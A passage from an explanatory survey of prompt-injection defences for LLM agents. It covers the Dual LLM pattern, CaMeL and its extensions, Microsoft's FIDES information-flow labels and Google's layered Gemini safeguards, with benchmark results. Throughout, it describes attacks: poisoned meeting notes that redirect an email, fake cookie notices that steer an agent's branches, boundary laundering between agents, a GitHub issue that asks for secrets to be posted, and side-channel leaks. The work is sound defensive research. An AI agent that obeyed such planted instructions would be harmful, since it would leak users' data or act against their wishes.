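He called his solution "pretty bad". Such an assistant is harder to build and worse to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker could also use a summary to persuade the user to paste private data into the attacker's website.

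The separation can stop data theft that a specially trained model fails to stop. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested SecAlign, a small Llama model trained to resist injections, in an agent that reads web pages. Reworded attacks still stole the secret 32.5% of the time. Splitting the agent into a planner and a reader prevented this theft, because the planner never read the page and the reader had no access to the secret.

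### A safe plan with the wrong address

The Dual LLM pattern protects an agent's control flow (which tools it calls and in what order) but not its data flow (the values that pass from one call to the next). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains this gap with an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, saying that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

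The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model finds the address by reading the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different address. The agent then makes exactly the planned calls in the planned order, but sends the document to the attacker.

### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL keeps both models and replaces the controller with software that also tracks the data. Below, "planner" means the privileged model and "reader" means the quarantined one.

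1. The planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter built for CaMeL runs the program step by step and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step involves understanding text, the interpreter sends the text to the reader, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a "capability" to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records.
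5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their capabilities. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

Unlike the capabilities in Hardy's paper on the confused deputy, CaMeL's are labels on data.

The researchers chose Python because language models already write it well. The design could also keep the user's emails private from the company that runs the planner. Reading text is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could do the reading.

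### Sending Bob the document

For the request about Bob, the planner might write this program:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("latest")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes, format=Email)
name     = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes, format=Text)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose everyone at the meeting can edit the notes, and the document is a budget that the user has already shared with Bob. The interpreter attaches these labels:

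| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | Notes file, through the reader | Everyone at the meeting |
| `name` | Notes file, through the reader | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | User's drive, chosen using the notes file | The user and Bob |

The policy for `send_email` might require every recipient to be permitted to read everything in the message. If any recipient isn't, the software asks the user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule as an example. The planner writes the same program in all the following cases, but the policy's decision depends on the values.

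| Situation | Recipient | Attachment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest notes, and Bob can already open the budget | Bob | Budget | Send |
| Honest notes, but Bob has no access to the budget yet | Bob | Budget | Ask the user |
| An attacker has replaced Bob's address | Attacker | Budget | Ask the user |
| An attacker has replaced the document's name | Bob | Another file that Bob can open | Send |

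The policy catches the changed address, which the Dual LLM pattern alone would have missed. But people often ask for a document because they don't have access to it, so the policy also interrupts many honest requests. The user gets much the same question whether the recipient is Bob or an attacker, and has to notice the address to tell which it is.

When the attacker changes the document's name in the notes, Bob gets the wrong file, but no secret leaks because he could already open it. A stricter policy could require the name to come from a trusted source, but it would also block the legitimate request, since the user told the agent to take the name from the notes.

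### Results on AgentDojo

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures from the CaMeL paper. Using OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains the two attacks that were counted as successful. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment described in a file that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's designers don't consider this an attack it is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

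Later tests by other researchers found that turning the policies on reduced performance much more than earlier tests had shown. Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) covers AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. None of these runs included attacks.

| Tasks | Model | Completed with policies off | Completed with policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
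| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Slack | GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

A better model makes little difference here, because the policies forbid data flows that the tasks require. In real use, a person could approve many of the blocked calls, so some of the failed tasks would succeed, but with interruptions. These tests cover only two of AgentDojo's four environments and use different models from the original test. Even so, developers shouldn't expect CaMeL to complete 77% of tasks when it runs unattended with strict policies.

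Much of the security comes from fixing the plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 banking task-attack pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a legitimate plan for the user's task would never include. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 runs that finished, compared with none of 588 with the policies on.

All these attacks came from the benchmark, and nobody had revised them to get past CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues had left CaMeL out of their adaptive tests. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a vendor that builds this kind of defence, argue that the field is repeating the mistake it made with filters. Their adaptive attack on Progent, another system that checks tool calls against rules, succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the fixed attack. However, they tried only one attack template on one weak model.

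### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues define this to mean that the agent makes only the tool calls its plan allows, and that the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted content may determine which of the plan's branches the agent follows, but it can't add a branch. CaMeL also guarantees a policy check before every tool call, but these checks protect the data only as well as the policies are written.

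Both guarantees assume that the user's request is trustworthy. CaMeL's planner would have treated the pasted prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise as the user's own request, and only a policy could then have stopped the theft.

The planner also reads the tool descriptions, so CaMeL assumes that nobody has poisoned them. The remaining assumptions are that the labels start out correct and that the interpreter updates them correctly.

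Even when all of this holds, a plan can be so broad that the guarantee offers little protection. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In two of the tests by Garby and colleagues, with the policies off, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and had a branch for every tool. An attacker could then use the file to select any tool the attack needed, without adding a branch.

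### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A plan written in advance works badly when the agent can only learn the next step as it works. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks of this kind, involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. For example, a checkout page might require a login that the user's request didn't mention.

CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while an undefended agent running GPT-4o completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that is weak evidence of security because it completed no tasks.

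Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring this kind of replanning. AgentDojo therefore barely tests for the problem, while every AgentDyn task is a worst case for CaMeL. Real work falls between the two, and neither benchmark measures how often it requires replanning.

The planner can prepare for surprises by writing branches in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents normally look at a new screenshot before every click, but this planner never receives one. Instead, it writes a program with branches for what might be on the screen, such as a cookie banner or a closed browser. At each branching point, the reader describes the screen, another model call checks whether the description matches a predicted condition, and the interpreter selects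 the branch.

These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one.

Foerster and colleagues say that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, and counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the defended agent completed 28% of the tasks. The undefended agent might also have failed some of them on a second try, so the true loss is probably a little smaller than these percentages imply.

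The result still shows that an agent can follow a plan written in advance for many tasks that seem to need constant observation. The choice of planner mattered more than which model read the screen. With three different screen-reading models, the success rate within five attempts on the same 60 tasks ranged only from 65% to 68%. Better planners may therefore recover more of the lost tasks, if they can anticipate what the agent will find.

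### Attacks that choose a branch

Every extra branch in the plan gives an attacker another permitted action to trigger. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one of their attacks, an advertisement on a web page imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the reader returns the position of the fake button. The agent then clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. The attack adds no instruction to the plan, so it doesn't violate control-flow integrity.

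CaMeL would usually handle this with a policy on the data, but software can apply a policy only if it can tell what an action does. When an agent sends an email, software can check the recipient. A click at a particular point on the screen might close a notice, delete a file or make a purchase, and software can't tell which from the coordinates alone. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their tests without such policies.

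They tried two checks instead. The first compared the reader's answer with the page's underlying code. It caught some fake cookie notices but missed others whose code also described them as cookie notices. The second used a different model for a second opinion, but that model had trouble catching fake notices without also blocking legitimate work. An advertisement with specially altered pixels got past both checks. Because both depend on a model's judgement, the design still relies here on the kind of filter it was meant to avoid.

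### Agents that give instructions to other agents

Large tasks often involve several agents, with one handing out work to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL separately in each agent doesn't protect the whole group.

In one example, a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent, summarises it, and tells a notification agent to send the summary. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinator treats the summary as untrusted data but has to include it in its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner reads the hidden instruction and adds a step to email the attacker.

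Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that it can happen in any group that has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, as long as each agent can use one tool's result in its call to another tool. In any such group, some user request will make one agent's plan depend on the untrusted data.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the example, the notification agent's planner would receive an instruction to send "the provided content" to Julie but would not see the content itself.

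They tested the fix on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. For each model, the table gives the share of 949 cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

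Ordinary CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in this test, and the rest all succeeded through boundary laundering. But the attacks came from the original benchmark, and an attacker who knew how the agents passed messages could target this weakness.

The newest models gained very little on this test. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the task completion rates of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 by an average of 13.4 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by less than one point more. Across all five models, CaMeL lowered completion rates by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL by another 3.2. The case for using CaMeL with the strongest models therefore depends on attacks that these benchmarks don't contain.

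### Secrets that leak through the program's behaviour

A program can reveal a secret without sending it. Security researchers call such leaks side channels, and the CaMeL paper demonstrates two against its own system. Garby and colleagues describe one kind that gets past the labels. Suppose a program sets a variable `rich` to true, changes it to false if the user's balance is below a million, and sends an email if `rich` is still true. If the balance is low, the interpreter makes the change and labels `rich` as secret. If the balance is high, it skips the change, and `rich` keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance is at least a million, so the policy allows the email.

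An attacker who controls only an email can't write this program, because the planner writes all the programs. The attacker could exploit the leak only if the plan already contained the pattern, so the leak is more a gap in the guarantee than a ready-made attack.

CaMeL can also leak secrets when a program fails. Software outside the interpreter then has the planner try again, and that software doesn't track labels. Whether an attempt failed can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and the retries can reveal more. A six-digit login code has a million possible values. If each attempt rules out half of those remaining, 20 attempts identify the code, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. CaMeL censors error messages to limit these leaks, but Garby and colleagues point out that this provides no formal guarantee.

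LLMbda, a language built for agents, closes both leaks. Its main security property, noninterference, has a computer-checked proof. If two runs differ only in their secret data, an outsider gets the same outputs with the same probabilities, except that one run may fail to finish. The agent avoids the retry problem by testing and repairing its program on artificial data before running it on the real data, so its earlier failures can't reveal real secrets.

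Researchers have made the most progress on this limit, but systems based on CaMeL's original interpreter don't automatically get the fix. Multi-CaMeL avoids that leak because it doesn't retry failed programs, but it inherits the missed labels. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer text.

### Who writes the policies

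Someone still has to write and maintain policies for what each tool may do with each kind of data. The CaMeL paper lists this work and approval fatigue as limitations. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of injection defences, left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because each group of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies.

CaMeLoT, the system by Nikolaou and colleagues, makes policies easier to use by checking the whole plan before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every path that the agent might take, and marks which values come from untrusted sources. A model checker, which is software that tests a rule against all possible paths, then looks for violations. A rule about payments might be:

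AG(send_money → ¬(recipient_untrusted ∨ amount_untrusted))

AG means "at every point on every path", so the plan may never send money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, the planner gets a description of that path and can repair the plan. This avoids running a long task that a policy would have blocked at the end.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every security ticket it opens. CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express such a rule. A language model can draft the rules from plain English, but someone who understands the organisation still has to check them. The model checker also rejects some safe plans, because it treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times.

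Garby and colleagues reduce the need for approvals by letting the planner "endorse" some untrusted values in advance. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the planner can mark the amount and account number from that file as acceptable for a payment. It decides this before the agent opens the file, so the file can't influence the decision. With endorsement, their agent completed 31 to 36 of 48 banking tasks, depending on the model, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on. For the two models also tested without endorsement, the number fell from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26.

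Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. The planner had endorsed the file, as the task required, and no label could show that its contents were false. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack but also couldn't complete the task when the file was genuine.

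False text also causes harm when the agent only reports it. If a hostile document makes the reader write a misleading summary, CaMeL shows it to the user, because displaying text is permitted. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this problem from its goals, and none of the extensions described here is designed to solve it.

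## Trust and secrecy labels in Microsoft's agent software

CaMeL writes its plan before the agent reads anything, so it works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers, lets the agent change its plan as it reads, but removes permissions depending on what the agent has read. After opening a stranger's email, the agent can still summarise it but can't make a payment without asking the user.

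*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES. Like CaMeL, FIDES uses information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which data carries labels that software checks before each action. CaMeL tracks the labels inside a program written in advance, whereas FIDES tracks them for an ordinary agent, whose model chooses each tool call after the previous one has returned.

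### Two labels and a rule for combining them

The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the data. The confidentiality label records who may read the data. It can be "public" or "private", or list the permitted readers by name.

When a model writes something, software can't determine which parts of its context influenced the result, so FIDES labels the result as if all of them did. The result is untrusted if any source was untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

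The agent's whole conversation has a label of this kind, which gets stricter as untrusted or secret material enters it. Researchers call this "tainting".

Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the tool's policy. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment or a deletion, only if nothing untrusted led to it. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. For tools that send messages, Costa and colleagues mostly require a call to satisfy only one of the two policies. If the user asks the agent to send a private figure to an outsider, and the agent has read nothing untrusted, the message goes out on the assumption that the user intended it.

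### Two emails that shouldn't mix

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to know them yet. Each email's readers are its sender and its recipient. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the readers

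{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without asking.

An injection detector would have found nothing here, since neither email contains an attack. But the rule is so broad that it would also hold back a reply to Marco that didn't mention sales. By the same calculation, the agent can't answer Priya unasked, although she wrote the figures, because the answer might repeat something from Marco's email.

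### A hostile issue on GitHub

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that people file on a project. The agent can read issues, read and write the project's files, and post public comments. An attacker files what looks like a normal bug report, but adds a paragraph that claims to have a maintainer's permission and asks the agent to post the contents of a secrets file. If this fools the model, the agent will try to post the secrets.

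| The agent's tool call | Decision | Label of the run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Allow | Untrusted, public |
| Read the secrets file | Allow | Untrusted, private |
| Post the secrets in a comment | Block, or ask the user | Untrusted, private |

The comment tool accepts only public material, and the run is now private, so the software stops the call. The file-writing tool is set not to run once anything untrusted has entered the conversation. That setting would have stopped the agent from changing the project's build settings if the attacker had asked it to.

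This defence does not need to detect the attack. The labels depend on where text came from, so making the text more persuasive does not help the attacker. Copilot had no such check when the EchoLeak attack used an outsider's email to pick out internal data.

The protection still depends on the developer's settings. The comment tool's limit covers only secrecy, so it wouldn't stop a comment that contained bad advice but no private data. The developer could also make the tool refuse untrusted runs, but an agent that sorts public issues reads untrusted text every time, so it could never reply without approval.

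### Hiding untrusted text in variables

In that example, the main model reads the hostile issue. FIDES can also keep the run trusted by hiding untrusted text in a variable and having a second model that has no tools read it, as in the Dual LLM pattern. Unlike that pattern, FIDES hides only the parts whose label is stricter than the run's.

Some tasks require the main model to learn what a variable contains. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it may open the variable, but this makes the run untrusted. A narrower option is to limit the second model to answering yes or no, similar to the fixed lists Willison allows. For example, if the user wants a calendar entry when any recent email requests a meeting, a policy can let the agent act on the second model's answer even though it comes from untrusted text. Whoever wrote the email can still flip the answer, so this option suits decisions where a wrong yes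 does little harm.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one of the benchmark's standard attacks, and checked the apparent successes by hand. They counted 152 successful attacks against an undefended agent, 20 against an agent that discarded unnecessary tools before starting, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against FIDES with its policies on. Labels and policies also stopped every attack without hiding, so the main benefit of hiding is that the agent completes more tasks.

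The table shows the share of tasks completed with OpenAI's o1 model when nobody attacked.

| Environment | No defence | Labels and policies | FIDES, which also hides text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84% | 44% | 61% |

Hiding text recovered about 16 of the 40 percentage points lost under the policies. With GPT-4o, it recovered about 8. Travel was the exception, because many of its tools may run in untrusted conversations anyway, and the variables only made the tasks harder for the model.

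Much of the remaining loss is deliberate, because FIDES is supposed to stop the agent from following instructions in a file that an outsider could have changed, even when the user asks it to. Over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

The attacks were all fixed in advance, but this matters less here than for a filter, because rewording an attack doesn't change the data's label. A bigger concern is that the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, and no company has such a list of future attacks. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software treated the amounts as trusted and hid the descriptions. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because its amount was large, then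 changed the password, and the run still counted as trusted. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so an outsider could trigger the same decision.

### Fewer requests for approval

The team later argued in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to labels. The undefended agent never asks for approval, whereas many real products ask the user before each consequential action. The team therefore counted how many tasks an agent completes with a given number of approvals. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning.

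Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user approves the email once instead of ten tool calls. The table gives results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs of its 97 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | With at most one approval per task | With unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
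|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels and policies only | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks without any approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. This is a strong result for products that ask before every action, but it is less relevant to products such as Claude Code, which now leaves most of those decisions to a classifier. The gain also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of the tasks without approvals, while FIDES completed 50.3%.

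On a browser benchmark called WASP, Kolluri and colleagues stopped every attack without needing any approvals, while attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded in 15% to 61% of cases. But the benchmark's only user tasks were posting a comment and voting for a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to choose its next action.

The approval figures assume that people approve the right actions and stop the wrong ones. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking people for approval less often won't by itself make them reliable. A mistake also has greater consequences when the user vouches for a whole email, because the agent then trusts any instruction hidden in it for the rest of the run.

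The extra steps also make tasks more expensive. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents with labels alone, 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES, and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia. The researchers hadn't yet tried to reduce these costs.

### What developers can use

In May 2026, Microsoft announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its free toolkit for building agents. It comes with the Python package from version 1.3.0 onwards, and developers switch it on for each agent. By default, it hides untrusted text from the main model. Developers can also do a trial run, in which the software tracks the labels but blocks nothing. Microsoft still describes the feature as experimental in its documentation and promises a version for .NET, its own programming platform.

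GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has added partial support for labels to Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and to its MCP server. Microsoft describes an experimental flag, `FIDES_IFC`, that turns on labels in Copilot CLI, but only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. The server can attach labels to its results if a developer requests them in its configuration. The labels don't block anything by themselves, so the agent's software has to check them.

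GitHub also uses labels in Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically on a project. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives the rules. An agent may write only to places that are at least as secret as the agent and no more trusted. It may read only data that meets its minimum level of trust. According to GitHub, the data's level depends on the author's relationship to the project and on whether the project has accepted the contribution into its main code. Software removes anything below the minimum before the model receives it. This filter checks the author of the text rather than its wording. It suits an agent that works only from maintainers' requests, but an agent that sorts bug reports from strangers must still read their text.

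Even with labels and the layers around them, a workflow can still have badly chosen permissions. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a vendor's guide, describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. Much as in Microsoft's example, a public issue steered a workflow that could read private projects and post public comments. Aident attributes the attack to the combination of untrusted input, access across projects and the ability to post publicly.

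Microsoft's newest controls for agents, from October 2026, are the Dynamic Permissions described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026). They give an agent only the access that an approved task needs and withdraw it when the task ends. This applies least privilege to each task, whereas FIDES changes what an agent may do based on what it has read, and an agent could use both. None of the FIDES releases adds the labels to Microsoft 365 Copilot itself.

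### Missing labels and tainted runs

Microsoft lists several weaknesses in the May release, the first being that developers have to label each data source themselves. The software treats output from any tool they forget to label as trusted and public, so an attacker's text could enter through that tool without the software marking the run as untrusted.

Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default, which treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted. That output still counts as public, however, so Microsoft's description of the default as failing closed is true only of integrity. In the GitHub example, if a developer forgot to label the file-reading tool, the secrets would be marked as public and the comment tool's secrecy limit would let them through.

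The second weakness is that one untrusted item taints the rest of the run. If the agent reads a stranger's issue, and later in the same conversation the user asks it to fix an unrelated spelling mistake, the file-writing tool will not run. The developer can remove the issue from the conversation, or start a new run for each task and lose what the agent has learned. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or weaken when the software condenses an old conversation.

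Approval requests also lack detail. The user sees the name of the tool and the label that caused the block, but not the full history behind that label. A warning that the run is "private" is hard to judge without knowing which document made it private. Microsoft shows how a more specific policy could help. Before the agent posts in a Teams channel, the policy looks up the channel's members, compares them with the permitted readers and shows the user who would gain access.

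The last limitation listed is that the second model can answer only single questions about the hidden text and can't hold a longer exchange. If the first answer isn't enough, the agent has to send another question.

### The work of labelling an organisation's data

A company that wants labels across its email, files and chats has to decide who could have written each item and who may read it. Microsoft has released a free gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and adds the labels. For each tool on a new server, someone has to describe the structure of the tool's results, write a function that computes the labels, and write or choose a policy. A company with ten servers and twenty tools on each would have to configure and maintain 200 tools.

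Some of this labeling can be automatic. MCP servers can already mark a tool as read-only, destructive or connected to the outside world. The gateway's designers suggest treating results from outside sources as untrusted and results that require a login as private. These guesses save work, but they are crude, so they block more legitimate tasks than precise labels would.

Even GitHub's data leaves room for judgement. Microsoft describes issues in private projects as trusted. The documentation of GitHub's labelling code, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), treats every issue as untrusted, including private ones, and trusts only the files of private projects. The stricter choice makes sense, because an employee may paste a customer's complaint into a private issue, and the customer then wrote part of the text. But it also taints many runs that contain nothing hostile. (The latest version of GitHub's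 code no longer includes this package, so the choice may have changed.)

Permitted readers are just as hard to label correctly. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. In that case the label is too strict, and the agent asks for needless approvals. They also say an organisation could run a document through an injection detector and mark it as trusted if it passes. This would block fewer tasks, but the system would trust any malicious document the detector missed, and Costa and colleagues warn against weakening the guarantee this way.

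### What correct labels let through

As with CaMeL, an attacker can still change what the agent tells its user. One AgentDojo attack makes the agent praise a particular hotel. Costa and colleagues don't count this as a successful injection, because it doesn't change the agent's actions or leak information. They suggest showing the user that the text came from an untrusted source.

An attacker may also change a detail inside a permitted action. In the FIDES tests, the payment policy checked whether the decision to pay was trusted, but not whether the account number was. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, the agent could take the account number from a hidden variable, so someone who edited the file could redirect the payment to themselves. A stricter policy could require a trusted account number, but it would also block legitimate requests, as with CaMeL.

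Small amounts of secret information can leak through the agent's choices. FIDES tracks the data that a tool call contains, but someone who can observe which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may infer something about what it read. Costa and colleagues left this gap on purpose because they thought closing it would mean forbidding nearly every outgoing action after the agent had read anything secret.

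Like CaMeL, FIDES trusts the user's request and the tool descriptions, so it doesn't stop attacks hidden there. The model can also make mistakes. If it misunderstands a trusted request and deletes the wrong file, every label is correct and the policy allows the deletion. Kolluri and colleagues therefore say that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not where approval exists to catch the model's errors.

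## Google's layered defences for Gemini

Labelling an organisation's data takes a lot of work. Google's assistant, Gemini, instead relies on several partial defences, so that one may stop what another misses, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, published in November 2026, follows one request through every layer. In the example, a user asks Gemini to find out why their electricity bill is $389, using the utility company's website and old statements in their email.

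### One electricity bill

By default, Gemini opens web pages and runs programs in a virtual machine in Google's cloud, on a system called Agent Compute Engine. The hardware isolates each machine no matter what text Gemini reads, so this limit is deterministic. An attacker who escaped from the machine would be in Google's cloud rather than on the user's computer, whereas the Claude Cowork flaw exposed whole Macs. But isolation doesn't protect the user's emails, because the task requires Gemini to read them.

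Gemini then collects the old statements and some web pages about rate plans. Suppose a fake promotional email contains hidden instructions to copy details from other emails and send them to an outside address. Classifiers scan every email, file, web page and search result for injections before it reaches the planner, the model that decides what to do next. These classifiers have the weaknesses of injection detectors described earlier. If they miss the instructions, the text enters the planner's context.

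Further checks in the model look for signs of injection and steer it to treat emails and web pages as information, not as orders. These checks are also probabilistic, and Google doesn't explain how they work. If they fail, the planner may act on the attacker's instructions, and the remaining layers have to block the resulting actions.

One of those layers is a set of fixed rules, outside the model, that restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Google combines them with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites. The rules check the address regardless of the wording of the email that led to it. If this layer misses a malicious address, any data sent there reaches the attacker and can't be recovered.

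Gemini now writes scripts to read the PDF statements and compare hourly use with peak prices. A layer called Policy Guardian inspects every shell command and file edit before it runs, along with any script a command refers to. Fixed rules quickly approve routine operations. Ambiguous or riskier commands go to a language model, which compares them with the user's request and the session history. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user, or tell the planner what was wrong so that it tries a safer way. It is also meant to catch the planner's own mistakes, such as an overly broad command after an earlier step has failed. If Policy Guardian misses a harmful command, the command runs inside the virtual machine, where it can damage the task's files and anything else the machine can reach.

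The scripts show that the user's heat pump has been starting at about 4 p.m., when electricity is most expensive. Gemini can report this and draft a message to the utility company without asking for approval. If Gemini tries to change something on a website or in a connected app, the Action Safety Agent compares the exact details of the action with the user's original request and the steps so far. It asks the user before any action with real-world impact, even if the user has told Gemini to "always allow" that site. A model presumably makes this judgement, since Google calls the component an agent. If the model wrongly treats a change of rate plan as harmless, the change goes through without the user being asked.

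The last layer is the user. When Gemini reaches the utility company's sign-in page, it pauses and gives the user control of the browser until they have logged in. This keeps the password away from the model. However, a hijacked planner could still use the open session afterwards, and only the Action Safety Agent would be left to stop it from changing the user's rate plan.

### How the design changed from 2025

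The mixture of rules and models goes back to *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, May 2025). Its "policy engines" check each action against fixed rules before it happens. One example rule blocks purchases over $500 and asks the user about those between $100 and $500. Such rules are easy to test and limit the worst-case damage, but they don't account for context. An agent that reads a document and then emails a summary may be doing what the user wants or what a thief wants. Models can judge the difference better, but attackers can fool them, so the paper recommends using both. It also suggests a crude version of Microsoft's labels, a rule that stops the agent from sending outside email just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source.

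A month later, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) listed five defences in Gemini itself:

- classifiers that remove hostile content
- reminders to the model to ignore instructions in that content
- software that removes outside images and suspicious links
- confirmation requests before risky actions
- notices telling users when a defence has stopped an attack.

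Google said that removing outside images closed the route EchoLeak had used. The 2026 design has counterparts to the classifiers, link controls and confirmations. It also adds the virtual machine and Policy Guardian, which Gemini needs now that it runs code.

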